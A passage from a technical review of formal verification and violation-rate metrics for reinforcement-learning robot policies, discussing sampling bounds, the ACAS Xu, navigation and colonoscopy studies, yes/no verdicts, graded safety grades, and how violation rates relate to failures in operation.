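Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible rate, so it requires more samples than necessary when rates are low. ACAS Xu networks 4.3 and 5.8 have violation rates of 1.43% and 2.2%. The inequality requires about 155,000 samples from each, but a calculation with the actual variances and the usual normal approximation gives about 3,300. Exact counting took more than 13 hours for this pair. In practice nobody knows the rates beforehand, but an exact binomial interval uses the observed rate and avoids most of the extra samples.

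Testing both policies on the same inputs can reduce the number of inputs needed even further. Suppose both policies err on 18.5% of inputs, only the first errs on another 1.5%, and only the second on another 0.5%, so their rates are 20% and 19%. The shared mistakes cancel out in the comparison. About 1,100 inputs, used for both policies, are then enough to rank them correctly with 99% probability, whereas separate samples would require about 17,000 inputs for each policy. Policies saved at neighbouring points in one training run are likely to share many mistakes.

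With many candidates, at least one bad policy is more likely to look good by chance, so each policy needs more samples. If the best of 100 policies is at least 1 point better than every other, picking it with the same 1% risk of error takes about 184,000 samples per policy, only twice as many as for a single pair.

A sequential test avoids using that many samples on candidates that are clearly worse. It samples all the policies in batches, computes an interval for each, and drops any policy whose interval lies entirely above the current leader's. The intervals must be somewhat wider than usual because each check adds a chance of error. With 100 policies, ten planned checks and an overall risk of 1%, a check at about 2,400 samples per policy removes every policy that is at least 20 points worse than the best. Under the same rules, separating two finalists that are 1 point apart can take nearly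 a million samples each.

Measuring violation rates precisely enough to detect a 1-point difference between two policies is seldom worthwhile. If a reasonable change to the precondition moves the rates by several points, such a small difference is a poor reason to prefer one policy. It makes more sense to decide beforehand what difference would matter, take enough samples to detect it, and use reward or success rate to choose between policies whose violation rates are closer than that.

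### What sampling cannot show

Sampling can never prove that a violation rate is zero. If 106,000 samples contain no violation, the true rate is below 0.0043% with 99% confidence, but the policy may still break the rule somewhere. Small unsafe regions are especially easy to miss when a network has many inputs. A region that covers a tenth of the range of each of twelve inputs makes up 10⁻¹² of the input box, and even a billion samples would almost certainly miss it.

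CountingProVe has the same limitation. Marzari and colleagues ran it on another ACAS Xu property, which holds for all 45 networks. For each of the five networks they report, it ran for more than three and a half hours and returned an interval with a lower bound of 0% and an upper bound between 2.26% and 2.88%. About 200 samples without a violation would support the lowest of those upper bounds with the same confidence.

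A verifier can settle whether a network violates a property at all. In the same paper, a standard verifier returned UNSAT for two networks on property 2, in 74 and 85 seconds. One of them, network 3.3, is also on the list of 34 networks that supposedly violate the property, where CountingProVe gives it an interval of 0% to 2.54%. That interval is consistent with the network either violating the property or satisfying it, but if the UNSAT verdict is correct, the network does not belong on the list.

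Sampling also cannot find every violation. It gives examples of inputs where the policy fails, but it does not show where an unsafe region ends or whether other unsafe regions exist. ProVe and the exact counting algorithm produce the rate and the unsafe boxes, and the boxes are useful to anyone who wants to repair or guard the policy.

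## Can violation rates pick the safest of many policies that perform equally well?

A designer who trains in simulation can easily end up with hundreds of networks that all do the task. They come from repeating the training with different random starting weights (seeds) and from saving the network at several points in each run (checkpoints). Corsi and colleagues proposed the violation rate in 2020 as a way of choosing between such candidates. Written out in full, the procedure looks like this:

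1. Train with many seeds and save several checkpoints from each run.
2. Discard every policy whose reward or success rate falls below a threshold fixed in advance.
3. Compute the violation rates of the remaining policies on the same properties.
4. Take the policy with the lowest rate, or the best performer among those whose rates are too close to separate.
5. Test the chosen policy again, on new samples and in new runs.

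A designer who checks several safety properties also has to decide beforehand whether to compare policies by their average violation rate or their worst one. In the tissue-retraction study, the policy with the lowest average still violated the spinal column property on 24.4% of the relevant inputs.

Policies that seem to perform equally well can have different true success rates. If a policy's true success rate is 95%, a test of 100 runs measures it with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so scores of 93% and 97% are weak evidence of any difference. Among policies that pass a performance threshold, a test of this size therefore cannot reliably rank them by success rate.

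### Why the performance threshold comes first

Without a threshold, the safe rate in the 2021 Verona paper's robot navigation and robot arm tasks is high at first, while the robot barely moves, and drops towards the end of training, as in the 2020 training curves for the same two tasks. In between, it follows the success rate up to its best values and then becomes unstable.

The starting value may be high partly because each property forbids only one action. The arm has six joints that can each turn in two directions, which gives twelve actions. Each of its twelve properties forbids one of these actions when the joint is at its limit. A network that always picks the same action violates one property on every input and the other eleven on none, so its average violation rate is 1/12, or about 8%. A network that picks actions at random gets the same average. Either would have a safe rate of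 about 92% without having learned anything.

The three navigation rules in the 2021 paper are even easier to satisfy. The robot must go straight if the target is ahead and the way is clear, and it must not turn toward an obstacle that is close on its left or right. A policy that always drives straight has a 0% violation rate, even though it will hit the first wall in its path. It rarely reaches a target, so requiring a minimum success rate removes it.

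In the 2020 paper's CartPole results, however, the safe rate follows the reward until the end of training. Corsi and his co-authors attribute this to the task needing little generalisation. Another likely reason is that the safety rule is nearly the same as the task. The rule requires the cart to push a badly tilted pole back towards the vertical, and a cart that pushes the wrong way drops the pole and stops earning reward. In navigation, a robot that cuts close to an obstacle reaches its target sooner, so the reward and the rule favour different behaviour. The violation rate is probably most useful in tasks like navigation, where taking risks improves performance.

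The late drop also means that the last checkpoint is often a poor default, because earlier networks may succeed just as often and break fewer rules. It is hard to tell from the published curves how often this happens in a single run, because each curve is an average over several seeds and, in the robot tasks, is smoothed over a hundred episodes.

### Choosing a controller for a colonoscope

Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, carried out most of this procedure for a simulated robotic endoscope, using yes/no verdicts instead of rates. The endoscope's tip, a capsule with a camera, moves forward at a constant speed, and the policy turns it up, down, left or right or keeps it straight. The policy receives each camera image as a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values. A bright area usually means the colon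 wall is close.

There are four properties, one for each direction. For instance, if the squares along the top of the image all have values between 0.8 and 1 and the rest have values between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not turn the capsule upwards. The properties don't restrict which of the other actions the policy chooses.

The researchers trained 5,000 policies on the hardest of four colon models and kept the best 300, judged by how often they reached the end of the colon and how few collisions they had. They compared two training algorithms, PPO and a constrained version called Lagrangian PPO (L-PPO), which is also designed to keep the time the capsule spends touching the wall below a limit. A verifier then checked 300 policies from each algorithm. The table shows how many violated each property.

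| Algorithm | Up | Down | Left | Right | Policies that satisfied all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
| L-PPO | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

L-PPO did better on every property, but only three of its 300 policies passed all four checks. If the checks were independent, about ten would have passed. The shortfall suggests that policies that avoid one forbidden direction tend to favour another. Pore and colleagues suspected a similar trade-off in their surgical arm.

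Corsi and colleagues report that one of the three safe policies reached the end of all four colon models, three of which it had not trained on. Its path was 0.81 to 0.92 times the length of the colon's centreline, and shorter than the PPO policy's on three of the four. Passing the checks evidently did not require a slow or roundabout route.

It is less clear whether the three safe policies were safer in use, because the paper does not compare their wall contact with that of the 297 rejected policies. The training curves show that L-PPO kept the capsule off the wall more than PPO did, but that is an effect of the training algorithm, not the selection. Passing all four checks also does not guarantee safety, since a policy that always kept the capsule straight would pass them and still run into the wall at the first bend.

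One result suggests that the properties matter in this task. The researchers marked the places in a colon where one PPO policy broke a rule, and most were at sharp bends. The policy therefore encountered violating inputs while performing the task, whereas the violations in CartPole were in states that the cart rarely reached.

All 300 PPO policies failed the "up" property, so only their violation rates could have been used to rank them on it. Violation rates would not help choose among the three safe L-PPO policies, because all three have a rate of 0%.

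### The Adversarial Rate

The "Adversarial Rate" in Corsi and colleagues' 2024 paper is the violation rate under another name, so the two rank policies identically on the same properties. The name suggests a measure of how easily small input changes disrupt a policy, because in most machine learning research, and at the start of the paper, an adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

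A true measure of sensitivity could rank the policies differently from their violation rates. One could take states from ordinary runs, draw a small box around each, and measure how often the chosen action changes within the box. By this measure, a policy that turns towards the obstacle throughout a large region would look stable despite its high violation rate, and one that switches erratically between two permitted actions would look sensitive even though it breaks no rule. The 2024 paper does not compute such a measure.

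Corsi and colleagues first used CountingProVe to get the violation rate. When the result was below 1%, they repeated the analysis with an exact tool, because CountingProVe is imprecise for low rates. In one of their two tasks, Jumping World, an agent moves across a grid to a target while avoiding obstacles in neighbouring cells. Its moves always have the intended effect, and the properties cover every possible collision, so an agent with a rate of zero cannot collide. In the other task, a simulated TurtleBot4 navigates without a map.

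In Jumping World, the researchers took five checkpoints from each of five seeds and tested each policy in 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions. None of the 25 policies collided, but all had violating inputs, with average violation rates between 0.05% and 0.09% depending on the seed. When they sampled near those inputs, collision rates rose to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

The paper concludes that verification finds dangerous inputs that random sampling misses. This is true of sampling by running the policy, because the agents seldom or never reached the states where the violations occur. But at a violation rate of 0.05%, about 9,200 inputs sampled uniformly from the precondition would include at least one violation with 99% probability, and a computer can evaluate that many in a fraction of a second.

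In the navigation task, the researchers kept only policies with at least 94% success and at most 3% collisions. Five PPO policies collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs, but in 17% to 23% of runs that started near their own violating inputs. When four of them started near the fifth's violating inputs, they collided in only 1% to 3% of runs. So the violations point to real weaknesses in particular networks, not just to starting points that are hard for any robot. A designer therefore has to analyse each candidate separately, because one policy's failures do little to predict another's.

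Rates can also change quickly within a single training run, so a designer cannot infer one checkpoint's rate from that of another saved 20 updates earlier. For one Jumping World agent, the paper maps the rate in each of the grid's 64 cells at updates 440, 460, 480 and 500. The average rate falls by about half between updates 440 and 460, then climbs most of the way back by update 500. At update 440 the unsafe inputs are concentrated along the bottom of the map, but by update 500 the highest rate is in a cell near the top right where it had been almost zero.

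Architecture affects which candidates are worth training. Among policies above the performance threshold, larger networks had higher violation rates. In navigation, the average rose from 1.69% for two hidden layers of 32 units to 4.59% for six layers of 256, and in Jumping World it rose from 0.09% to 0.20%. Each average covers only four policies, but the rate rose in both tasks. The activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit, had no consistent effect. The swish function gave the lowest rate of those tested in Jumping World and the highest in navigation.

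### Would choosing by rate change the choice?

Corsi and colleagues did not use the rates to pick a policy, but their results show which one they would have picked by each criterion. They also trained four navigation policies with another algorithm, TD3. The last column gives the collision rate in tests near each policy's own violating inputs.

| Group and criterion | Success rate | Violation rate | Collisions, ordinary runs | Collisions near violations |
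|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, either criterion | 95% | 0.05% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Navigation (PPO), highest success | 98% | 2.1% | 1 ± 0.4% | 20% |
| Navigation (PPO), lowest violation rate | 95% | 0.8% | 1 ± 0.9% | 19% |
| Navigation (TD3), highest success (tie) | 98% | 6.5% | 2 ± 1.5% | 34% |
| Navigation (TD3), highest success (tie) | 98% | 4.5% | 1 ± 0.6% | 26% |
| Navigation (TD3), lowest violation rate | 96% | 1.0% | 1 ± 0.4% | 12% |

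In Jumping World, the violation rate would have changed nothing. The five seeds fall into the same order by success rate as by violation rate, apart from a tie, so the designer could have skipped the verification and picked the same one. (The failed runs there were endless loops, which break no safety rule.)

Among the TD3 policies, the two most successful have the highest violation rates, as one would expect if they succeed by taking risks. Choosing by violation rate would have selected a policy whose success rate is 2 points lower but which is much less likely to collide when it starts near one of its weak spots. In ordinary runs, however, the difference in collisions is within the reported spread.

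The PPO navigation policies provide the least support for choosing a policy by its violation rate. The one with the lowest violation rate has a success rate 3 points below that of the most successful policy, and the two have about the same collision rate, both in ordinary runs and near violating inputs. Across the five PPO policies, violation rate has almost no correlation with collision rate near violating inputs, but the four TD3 policies rank in the same order on both measures. Either pattern could be due to chance because there are so few policies.

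Ordinary collision rates are hard to compare because they are rounded and differ only slightly. To put policies with collision rates of 1% and 2% in the right order with 99% probability, a designer needs about 1,600 simulated runs of each. For policies with violation rates of 1.0% and 4.5%, the designer needs only about 230 samples of each, and each sample takes a single pass through the network instead of a whole run. This is an advantage when there are hundreds of candidates, but only if policies with lower violation rates also fail less.

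### When a difference is a reason to choose

The usual argument for choosing policies by violation rate is that policies with equal rewards have very different rates. The method needs such differences, but they are not enough to justify it, since the sum of a network's weights also differs between checkpoints and nobody would choose a policy by that. The violation rate is a good criterion only if the differences appear again when the rates are remeasured and the rate predicts failures that the performance figures do not already reveal.

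A second measurement matters because the lowest of many estimated violation rates is usually low partly by chance. Suppose 100 policies all have a true violation rate of 10%, and a designer tests each on 1,000 inputs. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 7.6% on average, although the policy with that estimate is no better than the rest. Testing that policy on new inputs would give an estimate of about 10%. An exact rate does not have this problem because it does not depend on which inputs the designer draws.

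Success rates and collision counts are prone to the same effect. *MoËT* (2019), a paper on policies built from decision trees, notes that reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent of supervised learning's separate validation and test sets, but that one can evaluate the chosen models again after selection. In its experiments on CartPole and the video game Pong, the chosen models' performance was very similar before and after selection. In the colonoscopy study, the runs on other colon models served a similar purpose, at least for the success rate.

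It is harder to show that violation rates predict failures. Marzari and colleagues stress in their survey that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. Two policies with the same violation rate can therefore encounter their violating inputs at different frequencies. Researchers could test directly whether the rate identifies safer policies by choosing one policy by its violation rate and another by reward or by collisions in test runs, then counting the failures of both in fresh runs.

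None of these studies uses violation rates to pick the safest of many policies that perform equally well. The 2020 paper goes no further than training curves. The colonoscopy study selects policies by verdict rather than violation rate, as did Amir, Corsi and colleagues when they filtered 780 navigation policies. The 2021 aircraft comparison compares violation rates with estimated collision rates, but only for six hand-picked policies. Until a study makes that comparison across many equally good policies, a low violation rate is a reasonable tie-breaker between policies that also do well in test runs, but a poor reason to accept a policy that collides more often.

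The experiment would not be difficult to run in simulation. Researchers would use each criterion to choose a policy from the same pool, with the same computing time. They would also pick one at random from those above the performance threshold, as a baseline for judging whether any criterion helps. Each chosen policy would then need several thousand new runs, including some in unfamiliar layouts, where riskier behavior is more likely to cause collisions. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many separate pools, because a single good choice could be luck.

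The fairest test of the violation rate would compare it with results from runs that start close to obstacles, in situations the safety properties cover. Ordinary runs spend much of their time in open space, so they provide little information about these situations. If choosing policies based on runs started near obstacles led to equally safe choices for the same computing time, there would be little reason to use the violation rate for selection, since these runs also show whether a bad decision ends in a collision.

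## When is a yes/no verdict enough?

A verdict is enough when a single violation would be unacceptable and at least one candidate policy has none. An UNSAT verdict means that no input in the precondition box breaks the property, so the probability of a violation is zero under every distribution of states within the box. A violation rate of 0.1% gives no such guarantee, because a robot whose daily route passes through the violating thousandth of the box will break the property every day.

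### Why a count of zero is weaker

In theory, an exact violation rate of zero would be almost as strong as UNSAT. A network's scores change continuously with its inputs, so if the forbidden action has strictly the highest score at one input, it also does at nearby inputs, and this region has nonzero volume. An exact rate of zero would therefore rule out every violation except those at exact ties. In practice, though, zeros usually come from grids or samples, which can miss such regions.

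Marzari and colleagues point out that an UNSAT verdict means a count of zero violations. But a count of zero on a grid or a random sample does not guarantee an UNSAT verdict. Most of the networks in this field consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Three such units are enough to build a one-input network that chooses the forbidden action only for inputs between 0.503 and 0.507. A grid with a step of 0.01 has points at 0.50 and 0.51 but none between them, so it misses these violations. Random samples can also miss small unsafe regions, as an earlier section showed.

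Checking a grid of inputs can prove that there are no violations if one also knows how fast the scores can change. Suppose the permitted action's score leads by more than 0.1 at every grid point, and moving each input by up to 0.005 can change that lead by at most 0.1. Then there can be no violations between points on a grid with a step of 0.01. But for a typical collision property with nine inputs, such a grid has about 10¹⁶ points.

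### Filtering 780 navigation policies

The best case for yes/no verdicts comes from *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, in which Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained policies to steer a TurtleBot3 to a target without a map. They used DDQN, which learns a value for each action, and Reinforce and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. They took 260 policies from each algorithm, using five checkpoints from each of 52 seeds. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% during training, so there was no reason to prefer one to another by that measure.

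The researchers checked each policy on six properties, three of which concern collisions. The first covers cases where the laser beam pointing straight ahead measures between 0.135 and 0.185 m, too close for a 5 cm step forward, and the other six beams measure at least 0.2 m, which leaves the robot room to turn. In these cases, the policy must not give "forward" the highest score. The other two collision properties place the obstacle 30 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead, where the robot's body would still hit it.

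The remaining three properties concern progress. The ideal property, that the robot eventually reaches its target, can't be written down without a map, so Amir and colleagues looked instead for endless loops in which the robot turns in place. One query uses two copies of the network, one for each step, and searches for an observation at which the robot turns right and then left. The robot is then back where it started, with the same readings, and because the policy is deterministic, it will repeat the two turns forever. The query for full circles chains twelve copies, since each turn is 30 degrees. At each step, the distance to the target stays fixed, the angle to it changes by that amount, and the laser readings shift by one beam, as described earlier.

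The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies violated each property.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Any of the three collision properties | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
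| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

The collision properties ruled out 752 of the 780 policies. The loop properties ruled out 26 of the remaining 28, and the two that were left were both trained with PPO.

More yes/no questions distinguished these two policies. The researchers asked whether a policy would ever drive forward with an obstacle at a given distance straight ahead, then used binary search to find the threshold to the nearest centimetre, which takes about seven queries. One policy could drive forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 m away. The other never did so with an obstacle closer than 0.88 m. The sensors only reach 1 m, so the second policy won't drive toward an obstacle at most of the distances they can detect.

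Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical robot and report that the ones their method had flagged behaved badly. They give a description and a short video without failure counts, so the tests show that the counterexamples can occur in reality, but not how often.

However, these verdicts are weaker than "no collision" suggests. The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, so to compare them fairly the researchers counted a violation only if the forbidden action won by a set margin. For the collision properties, they chose a margin larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores in ordinary runs. But the robot drives forward whenever that action scores highest, however narrowly. An UNSAT verdict therefore rules out only collisions that the policy chooses by at least the set margin, and the two surviving policies could still choose one by a margin typical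 of their ordinary decisions. A designer who needs a guarantee would have to set the margin to zero.

A similar condition applies to the Reinforce and PPO policies, which pick actions at random during training. The researchers verified a version that always takes the preferred action, so the verdict holds only if the robot runs that version too.

### Could a faster search have done the same?

A gradient attack starts from one input and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that most favours the forbidden action. It is much faster than a verifier, but it cannot prove that there are no violations. Amir and colleagues ran one on the three collision properties, using the same margins, and it found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126.

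The attack also missed more violations for some algorithms than for others, which distorts the comparison between them. It found 671 of the 761 violations by Reinforce policies but only 405 of the 765 by DDQN policies. Someone relying on the attack would have concluded that DDQN was much safer than Reinforce, although the verifier found almost no difference.

The verifier was compared with a fairly weak attack, which started only from the centre of each box and took 40 steps of 0.01. The attack could therefore move each input by at most 0.4, too little to reach the ends of the range for the target's direction. An attack from many random starting points would probably have found more violations, and uniform sampling might have too. But neither could have produced the UNSAT verdicts that the final choice relied on.

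### When every candidate fails

Two policies passed the filter partly because the pool was so large. A random sample of 100 from the 260 PPO policies would have had a 38% chance of including neither.

Yes/no verdicts cannot rank candidates when all of them fail, as with the 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2. This is likely when the property is broad. In the navigation study, 91% of the collision queries found a violation.

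Ranking policies by violation rate is more sensible than counting the properties each one fails, provided that the properties matter about equally. A count would rank a policy that violates one property on half the relevant inputs above a policy that violates two properties on a millionth of them.

### When the lower rate belongs to the worse policy

The difficulty is that rules often do not matter equally. Suppose a designer has two delivery robots to choose from and has measured their violation rates on three properties:

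| Property | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Do not drive into an obstacle straight ahead | 2% | 0% (UNSAT) |
| Do not turn towards an obstacle half a metre away | 1% | 6% |
| Do not stop when the way is clear | 3% | 9% |
| Mean | 2% | 5% |

Policy A has the lower average violation rate and the lower worst rate, 3% against 9%. But A sometimes drives into an obstacle, while a verifier has proved that B never chooses to. B's mistakes cause delays or leave enough room to correct them.

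Giving the collision property more weight can make B's average better than A's, but the weight needed depends on how often A drives into obstacles. If the other two properties share the remaining weight equally, the collision property needs more than 73% of the total. If A drove into obstacles on 0.02% of the inputs instead of 2%, it would need more than 99.6%. For any weight below 100%, better behaviour on the other properties will outweigh a small enough violation rate on the critical one, so a weighted average cannot express a rule that a policy must never break.

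B is not the better robot in every setting. If the robots are light and slow, an occasional bump may be less of a problem than constant stopping. The collision property is then not critical, and the designer can reasonably trade it off against the other properties.

### Grading how serious a violation is

Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, propose using more than two verdicts, as does Marzari's thesis. The analyst classifies each possible output as safe, tolerable or unsafe. The verifier then computes an interval for each output's score, as in ProVe, and lists every output that could score highest. If all the listed outputs are safe, the verdict is "safe". If the list also includes tolerable outputs but no unsafe ones, the verdict is "abstract safe".

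The paper's example is a robot that reads road signs. When part of the image is altered, the score for "stop" lies in [1, 3] and the score for "yield" in [2, 4]. The intervals overlap, so an ordinary verifier must do more work to tell which sign the network will choose. But both signs call for caution, and confusing them is far less dangerous than reading either as a speed limit. If the analyst has grouped the two signs, the verifier can stop and return "abstract safe". Any network that is safe is also abstract safe, so the extra grade never contradicts the stricter one.

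The researchers tried this on a publicly available policy for a simulated robot that follows a person around a home. They chose three risky situations and disturbed the camera image in three ways: a bright patch, noise across the whole image, and dead pixels. In one situation, the person walks towards the robot, which should back away quickly without turning. Backing away while turning counts as tolerable. The policy's response was tolerable with the bright patch and with the noise, but unsafe with the dead pixels. All three responses would have counted as failures under a yes/no verdict. Across all nine combinations of situation and disturbance, four responses were safe, four were tolerable and one was unsafe.

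Coarser grades can also reduce computing time. In a test on 50 images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the verifier had 100 seconds to decide whether slight changes to an image could change its label. At the larger of two disturbance levels, it ran out of time on 12 images when the label had to be exactly right, eight when confusion within groups such as mammals was tolerable, and four when only animals and vehicles had to be kept apart. A policy's actions may not fall into groups as easily as these image classes do. Verification with coarser grades is also still NP-complete, so the worst cases remain as hard as before.

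The grades depend on the analyst's judgement, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge. In the CIFAR10 test, the horse belongs with both the mammals and the land vehicles, so mistaking a horse for a car counts as tolerable. An analyst could get a better verdict by moving more outputs into the tolerable group, which is a good reason to fix the groups before running the verifier.

A grade describes the worst action a policy might choose, whereas a violation rate describes how much of the box leads to a bad one. The two are easily combined by reporting the shares of the box on which the policy's action is safe, tolerable, and unsafe. In a small example with five outputs, the same researchers mapped where the network chose a tolerable output and found that it did so only in a small corner of the box.

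### Verdicts for critical properties, rates for the rest

The delivery robot example suggests accepting only policies with an UNSAT verdict on every critical property, then choosing among them by performance and by violation rate on the other properties. This rule would select policy B, however small A's violation rate on the collision property.

This rule would have kept 28 of the 780 navigation policies, 24 from PPO and four from Reinforce, if the three collision properties were the critical ones. The actual filter was just as strict about loops and kept two, one of them extremely cautious. Since an endless loop is a failure but rarely a dangerous one, the designer could instead have ranked the 28 by the share of observations that lead to a loop, by success rate, and by how close they would go to an obstacle. Some of the 26 rejected policies might have controlled a robot better than the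 extremely cautious one that was kept.

Another advantage of the rule is that checking hundreds of policies does not weaken the guarantee for those that pass, because an UNSAT verdict is not an estimate. The lowest of many estimated violation rates, by contrast, is partly due to luck, as the previous section explained.

A yes/no verdict also need not take much computation. A single counterexample is enough to reject a policy on a critical property, so the designer can search with random samples and gradient attacks first, then run the slower verifier only on policies for which they find no counterexample. When Marzari and colleagues ran a standard verifier on five ACAS Xu networks, the two UNSAT verdicts took nine or ten times as long as the three SAT verdicts.

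The rule can reject every policy for two reasons. The critical property's precondition may be so broad that it includes inputs no real sensor would produce, and every policy fails on some of them. The remedy is a more realistic precondition. Or the precondition may be reasonable, but none of the policies satisfies the property, as happened with the 300 PPO policies for the colonoscope. The designer then has to train more policies, change the training, or add another safeguard. Picking the policy with the lowest violation rate may be the best available choice at that point, but it means giving up the requirement, and the designer should say so.

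The verdict must also come from the exact network that will run on the robot, because a few more episodes of training can invalidate a guarantee. In the navigation study, Amir and colleagues counted how often a policy satisfied one of the full-circle properties at one checkpoint and violated it at a later one. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO.

### When the verifier runs out of time

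Some queries end with no verdict. In the navigation study, the single-step collision queries usually took seconds and the two-step loop queries minutes, but the twelve-step queries usually took hours, and 29% of them timed out at the 12-hour limit. Each network has 32 ReLU units, so a twelve-step query, which contains twelve copies of the network, has 384. The number of cases a verifier may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of units. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, give this repeated use of the network as a reason policies are harder to verify than, say, image classifiers.

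A timeout counts as neither a pass nor a failure, but leaving timeouts out of the totals can be misleading. Amir and colleagues report the share of completed full-circle queries that found a violation. The last column shows how far the true share could differ, depending on how the unfinished queries would have turned out.

| Algorithm | Violations among completed queries | Queries without a verdict | Possible share over all queries |
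|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 44.8% | 52% | 22% to 73% |
| Reinforce | 30.7% | 22% | 24% to 46% |
| PPO | 12.4% | 13% | 11% to 24% |

PPO did better than Reinforce whatever the missing verdicts would have been, though only narrowly in the worst case. DDQN's ranking is uncertain because more than half of its queries have no verdict. The timeouts did not affect which policies the filter rejected, since each of the 778 it rejected had at least one confirmed violation.

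For a property that is not critical, an estimated violation rate can take the place of the missing verdict. For a critical one, the policy stays out until somebody settles the question, and there are better ways to do that than simply waiting longer:

- **Ask an easier question that implies the answer.** A robot that turns left twelve times in a row must also turn left four times in a row. If a verifier proves that it never does the latter, the full circle is impossible, and the query needs only four copies of the network. If the shorter query finds a violation, the longer one remains open.
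- **Split the box.** The verifier can check the pieces separately and in parallel. If time runs out again, the designer at least knows which part of the box is still undecided.
- **Accept a coarser grade**, if the analyst fixed the grades beforehand. Proof that the policy never takes an unsafe action may be within reach even when proof that it always takes the best one is not.
- **Train a smaller network.** The navigation researchers used 16 units per layer where earlier work had used 64, and three actions instead of five, partly to make verification easier. They report similar performance.

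## Does a lower violation rate mean fewer failures in operation?

A lower violation rate does not necessarily mean fewer failures in operation. The rate does not account for how often a policy encounters each input, and a policy that makes a bad decision may recover before anything goes wrong. It helps to distinguish the violation rate from the **encounter rate**, which is the share of steps on which the policy encounters a violating input while it runs, and the **rollout failure rate**, which is the share of runs that end in harm, such as a collision.

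One robot in the first section wrongly turns right only when the gap on its left is also narrow, which gives it a violation rate of about 14%. In an open warehouse, it would seldom have obstacles close on both sides, so its encounter rate would be near zero. In a building full of narrow corridors, it might encounter such inputs often. The violation rate is the same in both buildings because the network is the same.

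### From volume to encounters

Write P for the precondition and V for the part of it where the policy breaks the property. Let *p(x)* be the density of the inputs that the policy meets when the rule applies, and let *u* = 1/volume(P) be the uniform density. If the rule applies at every step, then:

*violation rate = ∫ u dx over V*

*encounter rate = ∫ p(x) dx over V = ∫ (p(x)/u) · u dx over V*

Let R be the largest value of *p(x)/u* anywhere in the box. Replacing the ratio in the last integral with R can only make the result larger, so:

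*encounter rate ≤ R × violation rate*

The inequality still holds if the rule applies on only some of the steps, because the encounter rate is then proportionally smaller. For example, if no input is more than three times as common in operation as in uniform sampling, a policy with a violation rate of 5% has an encounter rate of at most 15%.

The same integral also implies that the encounter rate exactly equals the violation rate times the average of *p(x)/u* over the violating inputs. The violation rate therefore overestimates the encounter rate if the policy tends to steer away from its violating inputs, and underestimates it if the policy tends to steer toward them.

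The inequality is rarely useful for networks with many inputs because R becomes very large. Suppose a robot has twelve inputs and the states it meets fill half the range of each. These states take up 1/4,096 of the box, so R is at least 4,096, and the bound exceeds 100% for any violation rate above 0.024%. For the surgical arm described earlier, R has no finite value because the arm's position inputs determine its distance input, so the states it can meet form a surface with no volume inside the box.

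Still, the inequality is a good argument for the metric when nobody knows where a policy will run. Among all the state distributions with a ratio of at most R, the worst one for a given policy has an encounter rate of R times the violation rate, capped at 100%. With R = 5, the worst case is 50% for a policy with a violation rate of 10%, but only 5% for a policy with a rate of 1%. A lower violation rate thus means a better worst case, unless R is so large that both worst cases are 100%, as they are here with R = 100. The real environment may also be very different from the worst case for either policy.

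### Is the violation rate an upper bound?

The violation rate is not always an upper bound on the probability of failure, although Corsi and colleagues called it "an upper bound for the actual probability of failure" in 2021. A year earlier, the same three researchers had written more carefully that it "usually represents an upper or lower bound", since some states are more likely than others. That statement is correct but not very informative, because any number is at least as high or at least as low as the true probability.

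The evidence for the 2021 claim is the CartPole comparison, in which the violations were in states that the cart rarely reached over 10,000 episodes. That policy's violation rate is probably higher than its encounter rate. One likely reason is that training tends to correct mistakes that reduce reward in states the policy visits. Another may be that the rule seldom applies. In the 2020 paper's version of the task, it covers only poles tilted by more than about 5.5 degrees, and a policy that balances well rarely lets the pole tilt that far.

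Neither reason holds for every task. In the navigation task, robots learned shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles, where the safety rules apply. The colonoscopy policy broke its rules mostly at sharp bends, which it had to pass to reach the end of the colon. The CartPole comparison is also only visual. It contrasts a plot of the most frequent states with a plot of the violating ones, and the first plot cannot show how often the cart reaches rare states.

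A policy with a lower violation rate can fail more often in operation. For example, policy A might break a rule on 10% of the inputs in the precondition but meet such inputs on only 0.01% of its steps, while policy B breaks the rule on 1% of the inputs but meets them on 2% of its steps. If these violation rates hold for the inputs each policy meets, A breaks the rule on 0.001% of its steps and B on 0.02%, which is 20 times as often. If steps are also independent, the chance of at least one violation in a run of *n* steps is 1 − (1 − encounter rate × violation rate)^*n*.

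| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10% | 1% |
| Encounter rate | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one violation in 200 steps | 2.0% | 98.2% |

Policy B has a tenth of A's violation rate but is almost certain to break the rule in any given run. This could happen in an ordinary environment, because B's encounter rate is only twice its violation rate, meaning that B meets violating inputs in operation twice as often as it would if inputs were drawn uniformly.

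Real steps are not independent, because a robot that is close to a wall now will probably still be close to it at the next step. Violations therefore tend to cluster, which lowers the share of runs that contain any. If B's violations came in groups of 20 consecutive steps, at most about 20% of its runs would contain one. But clustering cannot bring B's share below A's in this example. A averages 0.02 violations per run, so at most 2% of its runs can contain one. B breaks the rule on 2% of its steps, so even if its violations were packed into as few runs as possible, 2% of its runs would contain one.

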